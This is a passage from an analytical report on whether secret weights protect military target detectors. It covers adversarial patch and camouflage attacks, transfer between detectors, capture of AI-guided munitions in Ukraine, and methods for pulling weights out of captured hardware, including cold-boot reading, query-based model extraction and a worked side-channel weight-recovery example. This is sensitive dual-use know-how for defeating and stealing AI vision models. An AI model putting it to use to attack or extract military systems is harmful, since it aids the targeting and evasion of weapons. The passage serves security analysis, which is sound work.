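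A pattern made with the weights of one frigate-and-cruise-ship classifier fooled that classifier on five of six test images. It fooled a deeper network, trained on the same pictures, on one of the six. It had no effect on the three classifiers trained on the larger collection.

The reverse test gave less clear results. On one image, a pattern made with a classifier trained on the larger collection fooled a network of the same depth trained on the smaller collection. The pattern was also more effective against a 50-layer network trained on the smaller collection than against one trained on the larger, even though the larger collection was the one used to train the attacker's model. Løkken and colleagues did not expect this and call their results somewhat inconclusive.

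That is fair with only six images, because a pattern that fooled an unknown classifier 20% of the time would still fail on all six in about one trial in four. They also trained a pattern against four classifiers at once, and each of the four then misclassified at least two of the six frigates as civilian ships. But they tested it only on those four, so the result does not show whether it would fool a classifier the attacker had never seen.

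### Patches between object detectors

The widest gap between attacks with and without an undefended detector's weights comes from a side experiment in *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025). A ten-step digital attack that used one detector's weights cut that detector's mAP from 33.51% to 0.02%. The same altered images cut the mAP of a related detector with a different backbone only from 53.74% to 45.03%, and an improved attack cut it to 43.31%.

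The gap between the two attacks in the 2025 experiment may be due more to how the transfer attack was run than to the value of the weights. The white-box attack destroyed practically everything and the transfer attack less than a fifth, which a buyer could read as strong support for secrecy. But the attacker used one surrogate and stopped after ten steps, and the previous section showed that this can badly understate a transfer attack.

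Patches usually transfer less well than changes to the whole image. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) took patches from work on image classifiers and tested them on five detectors they weren't designed for, and mAP fell by only 3.0 to 4.4 points. With natural image noise added, the total loss was 16 to 21 points. The comparison doesn't include noise alone, so the noise may have caused most of that loss by itself.

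Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, made a much broader comparison. They computed ten patches on each of 28 fast detectors, pasted all 280 onto people in test photographs, and measured how far each patch lowered the mAP of every detector. The patches often did considerable damage to detectors with quite different architectures. Larger models usually produced patches that transferred better than those from smaller models of the same family. The best surrogates were large versions of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, which were also among the hardest to fool. (This goes against the finding for small digit classifiers that simple surrogates work best.)

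Their grid also shows that a white-box test can overstate a detector's robustness. Patches made with most of the other detector families did more damage to YOLO-NAS than patches made with YOLO-NAS itself. Having the weights cannot have hurt the attack, so the patch search must have worked badly on that architecture. If a contractor had tested a YOLO-NAS detector only with patches made from its own weights, an enemy with a different public model could have pushed its accuracy below the reported figure.

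All 28 detectors were sensitive to a plain mid-grey square. Bayer and colleagues suspect this is because training software commonly fills empty parts of an image with that grey. If so, an enemy could exploit this weakness without weights, a surrogate or any calculation, which is a reason to include plain patches in any test.

Every detector in the study was also trained on the same public dataset, COCO, so even the attackers without the weights used detectors that shared the target's training data. Bayer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Staff and others in which attacks transferred better the more two detectors' training data overlapped. A contractor's detector trained on secret imagery might therefore resist transferred attacks better than these results suggest.

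Older studies found larger obstacles to transfer between architectures. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), patches computed on YOLOv2 succeeded on average 10.5% to 13.8% of the time against YOLOv3 and did not transfer to two R-CNN detectors. Against YOLOv3, the attack worked very well from some angles but poorly from the side of the car. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) reported that patches computed on YOLO worked on Faster R-CNN, but patches computed on Faster R-CNN had little effect on YOLO. By 2026, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reported successful transfer in both directions.

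The 2019 study also found that patches transferred well to retrained copies of the model used to make them. That matches the second row of RAND's table, where an attacker with the data and the architecture did almost as well as one with the weights.

### Aerial, infrared and radar images

Most of these tests used photographs of people or everyday objects from close by. A munition sees vehicles from above, and they are small in the frame. Patches can still work on such images when the attacker adds them digitally. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), patches cut a vehicle detector's mAP from 34.15% to between 6.38% and 13.50% in tests with simulated weather. Patterns placed around a vehicle reduced detection more than patterns on the vehicle itself, but they can't hide a vehicle that is moving. Training the patches on simulated weather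 did not help, so an attacker can skip that step.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that transfer patches trained on low-resolution pictures usually perform poorly in high-resolution driving scenes. This can help the defender, but an enemy who has examined a captured camera knows which resolution to train for, even without the weights.

An infrared camera gives less protection than the TNO table suggests if the attacker prepares for it. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a colour-based patch meant to fool detectors that combine visible and infrared images, and tests it on drone images of vehicles. It compares white-box attacks with transfers between detectors and reports that the patches still worked on detectors the attacker had not used. This weakens the argument that combining sensors defeats patches, at least for these two sensors and in digital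 tests.

Radar differs because the most practical attack needs no knowledge of the model. Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send a radar pulse straight back and appear as bright spots in a radar image. A one-foot reflector at the centre of each vehicle cut a detector's mAP from 57% to 32%. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. The researchers also used the detector's loss function to search for the best positions for three reflectors. The search clustered them near one vehicle, a placement an enemy could have guessed without the model. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored its mAP to 56%.

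They conclude more broadly, from a test on recorded speech, that simple distortions reduce a model's accuracy more than even an attacker who knows everything about it. A speaker-recognition model identified 82% of voices correctly. A calculated attack lowered this to 70%, while adding static lowered it to 56% and slightly reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32%. However, the attacker had computed the attack on a different model, one that transcribes speech, so this was a transfer attack. The test therefore does not show what an attacker with the speaker-recognition model's weights could have done.

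### A defence that passes one test and fails the other

Keeping the weights secret may do almost nothing to protect an undefended model, like those discussed so far, from a determined attacker. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the most damaging of their transfer attacks reduced ordinary classifiers to 0.0% accuracy on all three datasets they tested, so access to the weights could not have lowered accuracy further. If a model has a defence, how much the weights add depends on which kind of attacker the developer designed the defence to resist.

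Their own defence, PubDef, is meant for attackers who have only public surrogates. During training, the developer repeatedly picks a public surrogate and an attack method at random, uses them to attack some images, and teaches the new model to label both the attacked and the original images correctly. Training against every public model would take a lot of computing, so Sitawarin and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by training method and chose one from each. They found that training method mattered more for the defence than architecture.

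They first considered training a separate model against each surrogate and picking one at random for each image. With four surrogates, and with the attacker and defender both using their best strategies, this gave 73.0% accuracy. A single model trained against all four surrogates did much better, with at least 90.4% accuracy against each.

Standard adversarial training makes the opposite assumption, that the attacker has the weights. At every step, the developer attacks the model as it currently stands. Here is how the two approaches compare when the attacker has only public models:

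| Dataset | PubDef, no attack | PubDef, worst transfer attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 88.6% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 50.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet | 78.6% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 36.2% |

A buyer who tests only with transfer attacks will choose PubDef, but will reject it after testing with the weights, because its CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy then falls to 0%. The adversarially trained classifiers, by contrast, were the most robust of the same architecture on RobustBench, a public ranking of models by robustness.

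The formula from the first section shows where the preference changes. Let q again be the probability that the enemy has the weights, and let w be the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy against a white-box attack. On CIFAR-10 the two classifiers do equally well under attack when

(1 − q) · 88.6 = (1 − q) · 68.8 + q · w

which gives q = 19.8 / (19.8 + w). Since a white-box attacker can also use transfer attacks, w cannot be more than 68.8. PubDef is therefore the better choice whenever q is below about 22%, however good the other classifier is. If w were 50, the balance would shift at 28%. These figures leave out the images that nobody attacks, on which PubDef is 10.8 points more accurate.

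Sitawarin and colleagues make a reasonable case that their attacker is the common one, because anyone can download a public model, while stealing weights or training a good surrogate takes skill and money. They assume that the attacker won't train a model, partly because training may cost more than the attack would earn. That reasoning applies better to a criminal than to an army trying to save its tanks. They also assume that the attacker cannot keep trying, for example because the defender catches them after one failure. This fits an attack on a munition fairly well, since a crew whose camouflage fails is unlikely to get another chance.

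### The Jeep trials

Most of these figures come from digital tests. RAND's researchers tested printed patches in the California desert, and the results were discouraging for the attacker, even with access to the weights. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the fuller account. The researchers computed patches on four versions of Faster R-CNN, printed them on sheets up to four feet square, attached them to a Jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed from a drone, mostly at 400 feet.

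The patches had worked in digital tests. The larger one cut the mAP of a detector trained on drone pictures of a Humvee from 0.71 to 0.02. However, the detector's recall, the share of real vehicles it finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. It still found the Humvee but also drew many boxes around nothing. On another detector, trained on aerial pictures of cars, recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01, so it missed almost all the cars. A large loss of mAP can therefore mean that a vehicle is hidden from a munition, or only that the munition has false detections to choose from as well as the vehicle.

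In the desert, Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. The RAND report, however, describes patches that made the detector split the Jeep into two objects at a height of about 100 feet but had no effect above roughly that height. The patches did not hide the Jeep in either account, and perhaps the team did not count a split box as a success when it wrote the stricter one.

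If that result held in general, the gap between R_bb and R_wb would hardly matter, because a patch that fails even when the attacker has the weights cannot do better without them. Zhang and colleagues add that even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, video at 30 frames per second would still reveal the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but successive frames look very similar, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next.

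The trials are weaker evidence about what an enemy could achieve with more effort. One patch was computed from satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so the 160-pixel pattern was 48 metres wide at that scale. It was printed 1.2 metres wide, about 40 times smaller. In a separate digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size cancelled its effect. The standard remedy is to vary the pattern's size and angle at random while computing it, but the researchers did this for only one patch, and it did not help. They tried only one attack method, and say that more work might change the result.

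Nor is 100 feet a fixed limit. What matters is how many pixels the patch fills, which van Lier and colleagues calculate for vehicles with a formula of this kind:

width in pixels = f · (real width) / distance

f = (half the image width in pixels) / tan(half the field of view)

If the drone's camera recorded 1,920 pixels across a 60° field of view, the four-foot patch would be about 67 pixels wide at 100 feet and 17 at 400 feet. Through a lens with a 10° field of view, it would still be 67 pixels wide at about 660 feet.

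RAND's claim that an enemy would need patches the size of football fields applies to sensors at 25,000 feet looking at targets up to 250 kilometres away. A loitering munition attacking a truck has to come close to it, so a patch on the truck appears larger in the munition's camera during the dive. If the munition selects the truck from far away and never checks it again, a patch that becomes legible at 100 feet is too late to affect the attack. If the munition keeps checking until impact, the patch could make it lose the truck in the last second or two, which may or may not be enough to save the truck.

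Later methods, such as the one Huang and colleagues used for their clothing patterns, deal more directly with the step from digital image to physical pattern. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) goes further and does the learning in the physical world, instead of computing a patch on digital images and printing it afterwards. Its tests used ten runs per object on several detectors, and results for a stop sign varied between detectors. Neither experiment involved a munition diving at a vehicle, so RAND's negative result remains more relevant for aerial views, even if its patches were poorly prepared.

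An enemy with the weights can also test the paint against a copy of the munition's detector, using real drone footage, and correct it until the copy misses the truck. RAND's researchers did not do this. An enemy with only a surrogate can run the same tests on it and learn whether the pattern survives paint, dust and distance, but not whether the real detector will miss the truck.

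## How platforms and munitions fall into enemy hands

An enemy who wants to test paint against the real detector needs a computer that runs it. Loitering munitions carry such computers across the front line and don't come back. The warhead should destroy the computer along with the target, but sometimes it doesn't.

### How a computer outlasts its munition

An enemy can recover a munition intact if it fails to explode or comes down before reaching its target. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times article, reports Ukrainian officials' account that some of the AI-guided drones Russia tested over the city of Zaporizhzhia in 2026 reached their targets but did not explode, which left them intact. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) describes a Geran-3, a Russian jet-powered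 attack drone, that ran out of fuel and landed in sand. The complete drone now hangs in the stairwell of a Ukrainian institute whose staff take such weapons apart.

Jamming can cut a munition off from its operator or from satellite navigation, so that it strays and comes down somewhere harmless. Designers can avoid jamming of the operator link by leaving out the radio. A Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, that Ukrainians recovered in 2026 had no control antenna or video link, according to Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*. This design resists jamming best, but a drone that cannot reach an operator or a server has to carry its entire model on board, so the whole model is at risk if the drone crashes.

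Even a munition that is shot down may leave something to examine. In *American Hornet*, Shumlianskyi (2026) reports that Russian forces have collected many remains of the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply trucks. A broken computer board can still carry a working memory chip.

An army that overruns a position may find unused munitions in their crates, along with the control station. An intact munition is more useful to the captor than any wreck because it may also give query access to its model.

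When a weapon is exported or resold, the risk of capture also depends on people the original owner doesn't control. Ukraine has flown the Hornet, a drone from an American manufacturer, in combat since 2025. Shumlianskyi writes that US Army personnel began training on it in May 2026. If the US Army's Hornets carry the same weights as Ukraine's, one that comes down in Russian-held territory exposes both fleets.

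### The odds of at least one capture

Let p be the probability that one sortie leaves the enemy with a recoverable computer. The probability that it does not is 1 − p. If sorties are independent, the probability that none of N sorties does is (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one capture is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

N counts only sorties that carry the same weights. With p = 1%, 69 sorties make a capture as likely as not, and 300 make it 95% likely. Solving for N gives the figures for other values of p:

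| Chance of capture per sortie | Sorties for a 50% chance | Sorties for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

The 1% is an assumption. It would be right if, for example, one munition in five failed to explode on its target, a quarter of those left a usable computer, and the enemy found a fifth of the usable computers. Real values for these shares are hard to find, because neither side has much reason to publish how many drones the enemy recovers.

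Sortie numbers are better known. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026) that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and most of the strikes used AI guidance (*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). If p were 1%, 10,000 sorties would leave about 100 recoverable computers. The chance of capturing at least one would fall to 50% only if p were about one in 14,000. The Ukrainian drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov estimates in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2Us a day in May 2025. At that rate, Russia would fly 69 sorties in about two days and 300 in six to ten.

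So the exact value of p hardly matters for a munition that an army uses in the thousands. It matters much more for one that flies fifty times a year, because the chance of at least one capture in a year is 39% if p is 1% and 5% if p is 0.1%.

The formula can also overstate the danger, because it treats p as known. Suppose a buyer thinks a new self-destruct device is equally likely to work every time, making p zero, or to be useless, leaving p at 2%. The average p is still 1%, but the probability of a capture after 300 sorties is about 50%, not 95%, because more flights don't help the enemy if the device works. This buyer would learn more by testing the device than by refining the estimate of p.

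Enemy forces can capture a weapon within weeks of its delivery. Russia received its first Shahed-136 attack drones from Iran in mid-August 2022, and Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage of one near Kupiansk on 13 September, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. The wreckage provided the first public documentation of the drone's use in Ukraine.

P is the probability that the enemy has a computer. The probability that the enemy has the weights, q in the first section, is lower if the computer is protected against being read. Even without such protection, analysis takes time. Researchers at the institute that The Kyiv Independent visited say that reconstructing a Russian technology can take months or years. They usually need four to six months to develop an effective countermeasure, while Russia can make further changes after two or three. But most of their work is on engines, radios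 and navigation, and copying an unencrypted file should be much quicker.

### The Sidewinder and the RQ-170

Countries learned from weapons captured intact long before weapons contained neural networks. In September 1958, Taiwanese fighters fired the new American heat-seeking missile, the Sidewinder, at Chinese aircraft over the Taiwan Strait. In the usual account, one missile lodged in a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it. China passed a Sidewinder to the Soviet Union, whose engineers copied it as the K-13. The Soviet Union and its allies used the copy for decades.

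In December 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone, and displayed it on television almost undamaged. Iran claimed to have taken control of it electronically and landed it, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran later built drones with the same flying-wing shape, and Israel shot one down in 2018. Iranian officials also said they had extracted data from the RQ-170's memory, a claim that is harder to verify than the copying of its shape.

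The Sidewinder was captured in its first weeks of combat, and the RQ-170 was a scarce, closely guarded aircraft that its operators expected to get back. Neither owner could safely have assumed that the enemy would have to wait years to capture one. Both captors mainly gained a design to copy, but an enemy who wants to deceive a detector doesn't need to manufacture anything like the captured weapon, so a capture could help a country that lacks the industry to build one.

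### Nvidia computers in Russian weapons

Ukrainian investigators have identified Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer module for running neural networks in robots and drones, in four families of Russian weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The evidence is stronger for some families than for others.

| Weapon | Basis for the identification | Reported role of the module |
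|---|---|---|
| V2U loitering munition | Ukrainian military intelligence, June 2025 | Searches for and selects targets |
| Shahed MS001 attack drone | A Ukrainian general's LinkedIn post | Recognises objects and chooses among them |
| Molniya attack drone | Ukrainian investigators; Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs | Chooses the final target |
| S-71M cruise missile | Ukrainian military intelligence, August 2026 | "May indicate" the use of AI |

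The V2U entered combat in the Sumy region in February 2025. Long War Journal reports that it carries a 128-gigabyte drive, which Ukrainian intelligence thinks holds terrain images for the drone to compare with its camera's view. Even hardware can be slightly misidentified. Long War Journal names the Chinese board that carries the module as a Leetop A603, while the intelligence statement quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) calls the minicomputer a Leetop A203.

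The claims about the MS001 in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* come from Major General Vladyslav Klochkov, who called the drone a "digital predator". Ukrainian military intelligence describes a Jetson computer in an upgraded Shahed more cautiously. United24 Media reports only that the agency believes the computer enables target recognition and guidance in the final approach.

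The S-71M evidence is also about hardware. Censor.NET's *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile* quotes the intelligence agency as saying that the module may mean the missile uses AI. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* adds that the markings point to a chip packaged in March 2025. Finding a computer that can run a neural network does not prove that it was running one, and no investigator has publicly described the software on either weapon.

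Nvidia says it does not sell its Jetson modules in Russia, but that many resellers offer used ones, which it cannot track. Resale also helps a captor who copies a model from a damaged Jetson, because they can buy an undamaged one, with prices starting at $249, and run the copy on the hardware it was built for.

### What investigators read in Zaporizhzhia

Investigators have described the contents of the computer in any detail for only one of the four, the Molniya. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian experts and officials told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station but left it to select its exact target there, most likely propane tanks.

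The officials said the module was not encrypted. They could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course, and they examined code showing which types of target it had learned to recognise. Mint, retelling the newspaper's reporting, says these included petrol stations.

Nobody outside the investigation appears to have checked this claim. The officials showed reporters the remains of two drones of this kind, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. But photographs cannot show what the modules store. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes the newspaper's evidence, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Mediafax, citing a Ukrainian outlet, reports that the Molniya that Ukrainians had recovered earlier carried a different board, the FlyCore FC-202. Russia may have tested more than one computer,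 or someone may have misidentified a part.

If the officials are right, the investigators had at least the list of categories, which MITRE counts as part of full access to a model. They probably had the weights too, because a drone that recognises propane tanks without a radio link must store its weights on board, and on an unencrypted module these would normally be as readable as the images. But none of these accounts mentions anyone copying the weights, running the detector on another computer or using it to calculate an attack.

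Defenders in the city have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware. The article does not say whether the idea came from the captured modules or whether the sheeting works. The list of target types would have been enough to suggest which objects to cover, and so would the attacks themselves, since local air defence officials had noticed that the drones went for pumps and tanks at petrol stations.

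### The Hornet and the striped trucks

Russia has captured AI-guided weapons too. In May 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, citing the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, reported that Russian forces had taken a Hornet apart. The article argues that Russia gained little because the drone depends on proprietary software, an advantage that capturing the airframe does not provide.

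That may be true of building a Russian Hornet, which would require working software for navigation, communications and control. Fooling the Hornet's detector requires only the weights and architecture of one network. Euromaidan Press does not explain whether encryption, damage or deletion kept Russia from obtaining the software. Shumlianskyi mentions a programmable self-destruct mode but not how often it works.

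The Russian analyses that Shumlianskyi draws on cover the Hornet's cameras, radio frequencies, motor and battery. They give its average target lock-on distance as 300 to 500 metres. An enemy who knows the camera, the lens and that distance can use the formula from the previous section to estimate how many pixels a painted pattern would fill. That estimate helps in designing a transfer attack, and encryption cannot hide the parts it is based on.

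Russian crews have also started to paint trucks with zebra stripes and, more recently, black-and-white swirls. The experts in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* think this could work because the detector was not trained on such vehicles. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says the developers would have to retrain it on thousands of images of painted trucks, and the Russians could then change the pattern. Neither he nor Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy suggests that anyone used captured weights to calculate the stripes, and bold stripes can be designed without them.

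The Russians could nevertheless get some of the feedback that a transfer attacker usually lacks by trying different paint schemes. With thousands of munitions attacking the same roads, they would eventually learn whether striped trucks survive more often than green ones, which would be a slow and noisy form of query access. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strikes, so a truck might survive because the detector missed it or because an operator preferred another target.

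### The law lets the captor look

An army cannot rely on international law to keep its captured models secret. In *From War Booty to War Learning* (Lieber Institute, 2026), the military law scholar Samuel White argues that existing law already covers captured models. Article 53 of the 1907 Hague Regulations allows an occupying army to seize movable state property that can be used for military operations. White reasons that if a state may dismantle a captured radar to learn how it works, it may also extract, analyse and reverse-engineer the model inside a captured drone.

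This is a scholar's opinion, not an official ruling, and White mostly discusses captors who use the model themselves. A state that retrains a captured model and fits it to its own weapon may need a new legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires its parties to review new weapons. An enemy who only studies the model to design camouflage is not obviously fielding a new weapon. That second use is the one that worries a buyer, and it seems, if anything, to raise fewer legal difficulties than the one White discusses.

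### Servers, rear areas and theft

Some military models stay far from the front. A network that sorts satellite images, for example, may run only on servers at a headquarters. Suppose an army has 20 such sites, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of capture in a year. The formula gives about a 2% chance that the enemy captures at least one site in a year, and 18% over ten years. The model's weights may therefore stay secret for most of its service life, whereas a munition's weights may be at risk within days of its first use.

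Losing a server in the rear can be more serious than losing a drone at the front. White notes that a captured drone may hold only a fraction of its capability if the rest runs on distant computers. An enemy who seized a server might obtain many models at once.

An enemy can also get the weights without capturing anything. An intruder in the contractor's network can copy the file, as can an employee with access to it. If t is the probability of such a theft over the same period, and it is independent of what happens at the front, the probability that the enemy gets at least one copy or one computer is

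P = 1 − (1 − t)(1 − p)^N

Theft at t = 5% only raises P from 95.1% to 95.3% for a munition that has flown 300 sorties at p = 1%. For a server that the enemy has practically no chance of capturing, the 5% is nearly the whole risk. The munition faced the same 5% risk before its first flight, since its weights were already on the contractor's computers.

Theft is also harder to notice, because a thief copies the file and leaves the original in place. When a munition fails to explode, its owner may know that it is missing and can start preparing a replacement model.

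## How a model is read from captured hardware, and what prevents it

A captured computer lets the enemy mount a white-box attack only if they can get the weights out of it. This may take minutes if the weights are in an unprotected file, or days if the enemy has to measure the emissions of a sealed chip and calculate the weights one by one. The enemy may not need the weights, because a computer that still works will process any image they give it.

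### Copying the file

The detector is stored in the munition as a file on a memory chip. If the file is unencrypted, as Ukrainian officials said of the Russian modules from Zaporizhzhia, a captor can connect the chip to another computer and copy the file, even if the munition's own processor is broken. The copy is exact and normally includes the model's architecture, because the munition's software needs it to run the model.

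Encryption at rest prevents simple copying. The memory chip stores the model file in encrypted form, and the processor decrypts it with a secret key when the munition starts up. This adds no weight, and it doesn't slow the detector in flight because the decryption happens beforehand. Most of the extra work is in managing the keys. Someone has to load a key onto every munition, and a munition with the wrong key cannot recognise anything.

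The decryption key must not be stored on the same chip as the encrypted weights, or the captor will copy both. Designers can put it inside the processor, in storage that only the processor can read. The captor then needs a working processor as well as a readable memory chip. Giving each munition its own key adds limited protection because all the munitions carry the same weights, so the captor only has to decrypt one file.

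### Reading the memory of a running computer

The processor must multiply by the decrypted weights to detect a truck, so a decrypted copy sits in working memory while the munition runs. A captor with an intact unit will look for it there.

Captors could try to start the computer with their own software and have it copy the memory. Secure boot blocks this by having the processor check each program's digital signature at start-up and run only those the manufacturer signed. Secure boot doesn't help if the signed software has a flaw that lets an intruder in, or if the contractor left a maintenance port open.

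Protected execution adds another barrier by reserving, for sensitive work, a part of the processor and memory that ordinary programs cannot reach. It suits a short key better than a whole detector, because the graphics processor that does most of the detector's arithmetic needs the weights, and on many chips it lies outside the protected part.

A captor can also read the model directly from the memory chips. Working memory keeps its contents briefly after the power fails, and for longer when cold, so in a cold-boot attack the captor chills the chips and reads what remains. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate threat from the one it studies and says that other defences can deal with it. One such defence is a processor that encrypts everything it writes to memory.

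The designer can also make the munition erase its key when the owner loses control of the weapon. For example, the crew could load the key just before launch, and the munition could keep it only in working memory. If the power fails on impact, the key soon disappears. A munition captured in its crate would hold no key, although a control station captured with it might.

A munition that lands softly with a charged battery still has its key, so it also needs a rule for erasing the key, such as when the munition has been motionless for a minute or when someone opens the casing. An overly sensitive rule disables munitions that the owner could still have used. Similarly, if the key exists only in working memory, a brief power failure in flight leaves the munition without a detector.

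Reliable erasure is the most useful of these protections because every attack in the rest of this section works only on a unit that can still run the model.

### Testing images on a sealed unit

If secure boot holds but the key survives, the captor has a sealed computer that still detects vehicles. They have query access, meaning they can feed it images and record its outputs. With enough pairs of images and outputs, they can train a surrogate to imitate the detector, a method called model extraction.

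*AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a NATO-organised conference, warns that a working replica of a military model lets an adversary develop and test evasion attacks offline. The defender would see nothing unusual until the adversary used them. The defences the paper examines watch for suspicious patterns of queries to a model on a network.

No one monitors an enemy's queries to a captured munition or limits their rate. At 30 frames per second, a captured detector could label about 2.6 million frames a day. At that rate, the 1,000 queries per image that almost completely defeated the *PubDef* classifier would take 33 seconds per image.

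A surrogate trained on the detector's outputs should also match the detector more closely than one trained only on the enemy's labels, since it learns the detector's mistakes too. In the formula from the section on transfer, a closer match makes the angle φ smaller and brings the transfer attack closer to a white-box attack. How much smaller φ would become for a military detector is an open question.

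Recovering the exact weights from queries is much harder. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mathematical methods for doing so apply only to fairly small or simple networks. The methods also rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically with 64-bit numbers, while the models the paper studies use 16-bit numbers.

The contractor can make queries less informative by having the munition output only steering commands. The captor then can't see the detector's bounding boxes or confidence scores, so training a surrogate takes longer. But the captor can still test a paint scheme, because that only requires knowing whether the munition steers towards the truck. They can show it film of the painted truck, watch its control surfaces, and repaint the truck until it stops reacting. The main weakness of a transfer attack is that the enemy can't try the pattern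 on the real detector, and a captured munition removes that weakness even if its weights stay secret.

### Recognising the architecture

A side channel is a physical trace, such as a chip's power use or electromagnetic emission, that reveals what the chip is computing. Different layers of a network take different amounts of time and produce different patterns, so the architecture is much easier to read from the emission than the weights are.

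Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, ran 15 well-known image networks on a Jetson Nano, one of Nvidia's older modules. They ran each network with eight sets of random weights and recorded the emission from the graphics processor. They trained a classifier to identify the network from a single recording, and it was right 99% of the time on sets of weights it had not seen.

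The test was easier than the task a captor would face. The classifier only had to choose from a closed list of 15, and the researchers used the same device for training and testing. They also ran the graphics processor at 76 MHz, far below its maximum of 920 MHz. The classifier would fail to identify an unusual architecture, though Horváth and colleagues suggest that an attacker could identify such a network layer by layer.

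Recognising a fine-tuned detector's architecture may give a captor the most useful result for the least work. The list included EfficientNets and MobileNets, whose pretrained weights anyone can download. Arakelyan and colleagues found that an attack on the public backbone alone could come close to white-box results. A captor who recognises the backbone from its emission can therefore download and attack the likely candidates, even if the fine-tuned weights stay secret.

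### How BarraCUDA recovers a weight

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered individual weights from a Jetson Nano and a newer Jetson Orin Nano. The Orin Nano belongs to the Jetson Orin family, which investigators have identified in Russian weapons.

A network layer multiplies many inputs by many weights and adds up the results. The processor cannot do all of this at once, so it builds up the total in steps:

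sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is an input, wⱼ is the weight that multiplies it, and sⱼ is the partial sum after step j. The processor stores each partial sum in binary digits. Storing a one has a slightly different electrical effect from storing a zero, and changing a digit has a slightly different effect from leaving it unchanged. The emission therefore varies slightly with the number of ones in the sum, or with the number of digits that change when a new sum overwrites the previous sum.

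An attacker who knows sⱼ₋₁ and xⱼ can guess wⱼ, calculate the partial sum that the guess implies and count the ones in its binary form. They repeat this for many inputs and check whether the counts rise and fall with the measured emission. The guess whose counts correlate best with the emission is probably right.

Suppose the secret weight is 5, the partial sum starts at zero, and the attacker uses the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7. For an input of 3 the product is 15, which is 1111 in binary and has four ones. The last column of this table is an invented measurement with some noise:

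| Input | Ones if the weight is 2 | Ones if the weight is 3 | Ones if the weight is 5 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Correlation with the signal | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.98 | |

The attacker picks 5, adds the known product to the partial sum and goes on to the next weight. (A guess of 10 would fit equally well here, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. The tie usually disappears when the partial sum doesn't start at zero, so it can help to work out the first two weights together.)

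A real graphics processor runs many calculations at the same time, so its signal is far noisier, and the attack needs hundreds of thousands or millions of recordings instead of four. It also needs several things from the captor:

- a working device, with its heatsink removed and a probe close to the electronics;
- the architecture, which the captor may have to recover first;
- an identical device that they can load with weights of their own choice, to learn when and where the signal appears;
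- inputs that they know, and in some cases inputs that they choose.

Nothing on this list would stop an army that has captured an intact munition, since it can buy more modules of the same type. Choosing the inputs is the hardest requirement, because the captor would have to replace the camera's signal with its own, and the munition's software may crop or rescale each frame before the detector processes it.

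Horvath and colleagues reported these costs and results for EfficientNetB0, a small image classifier:

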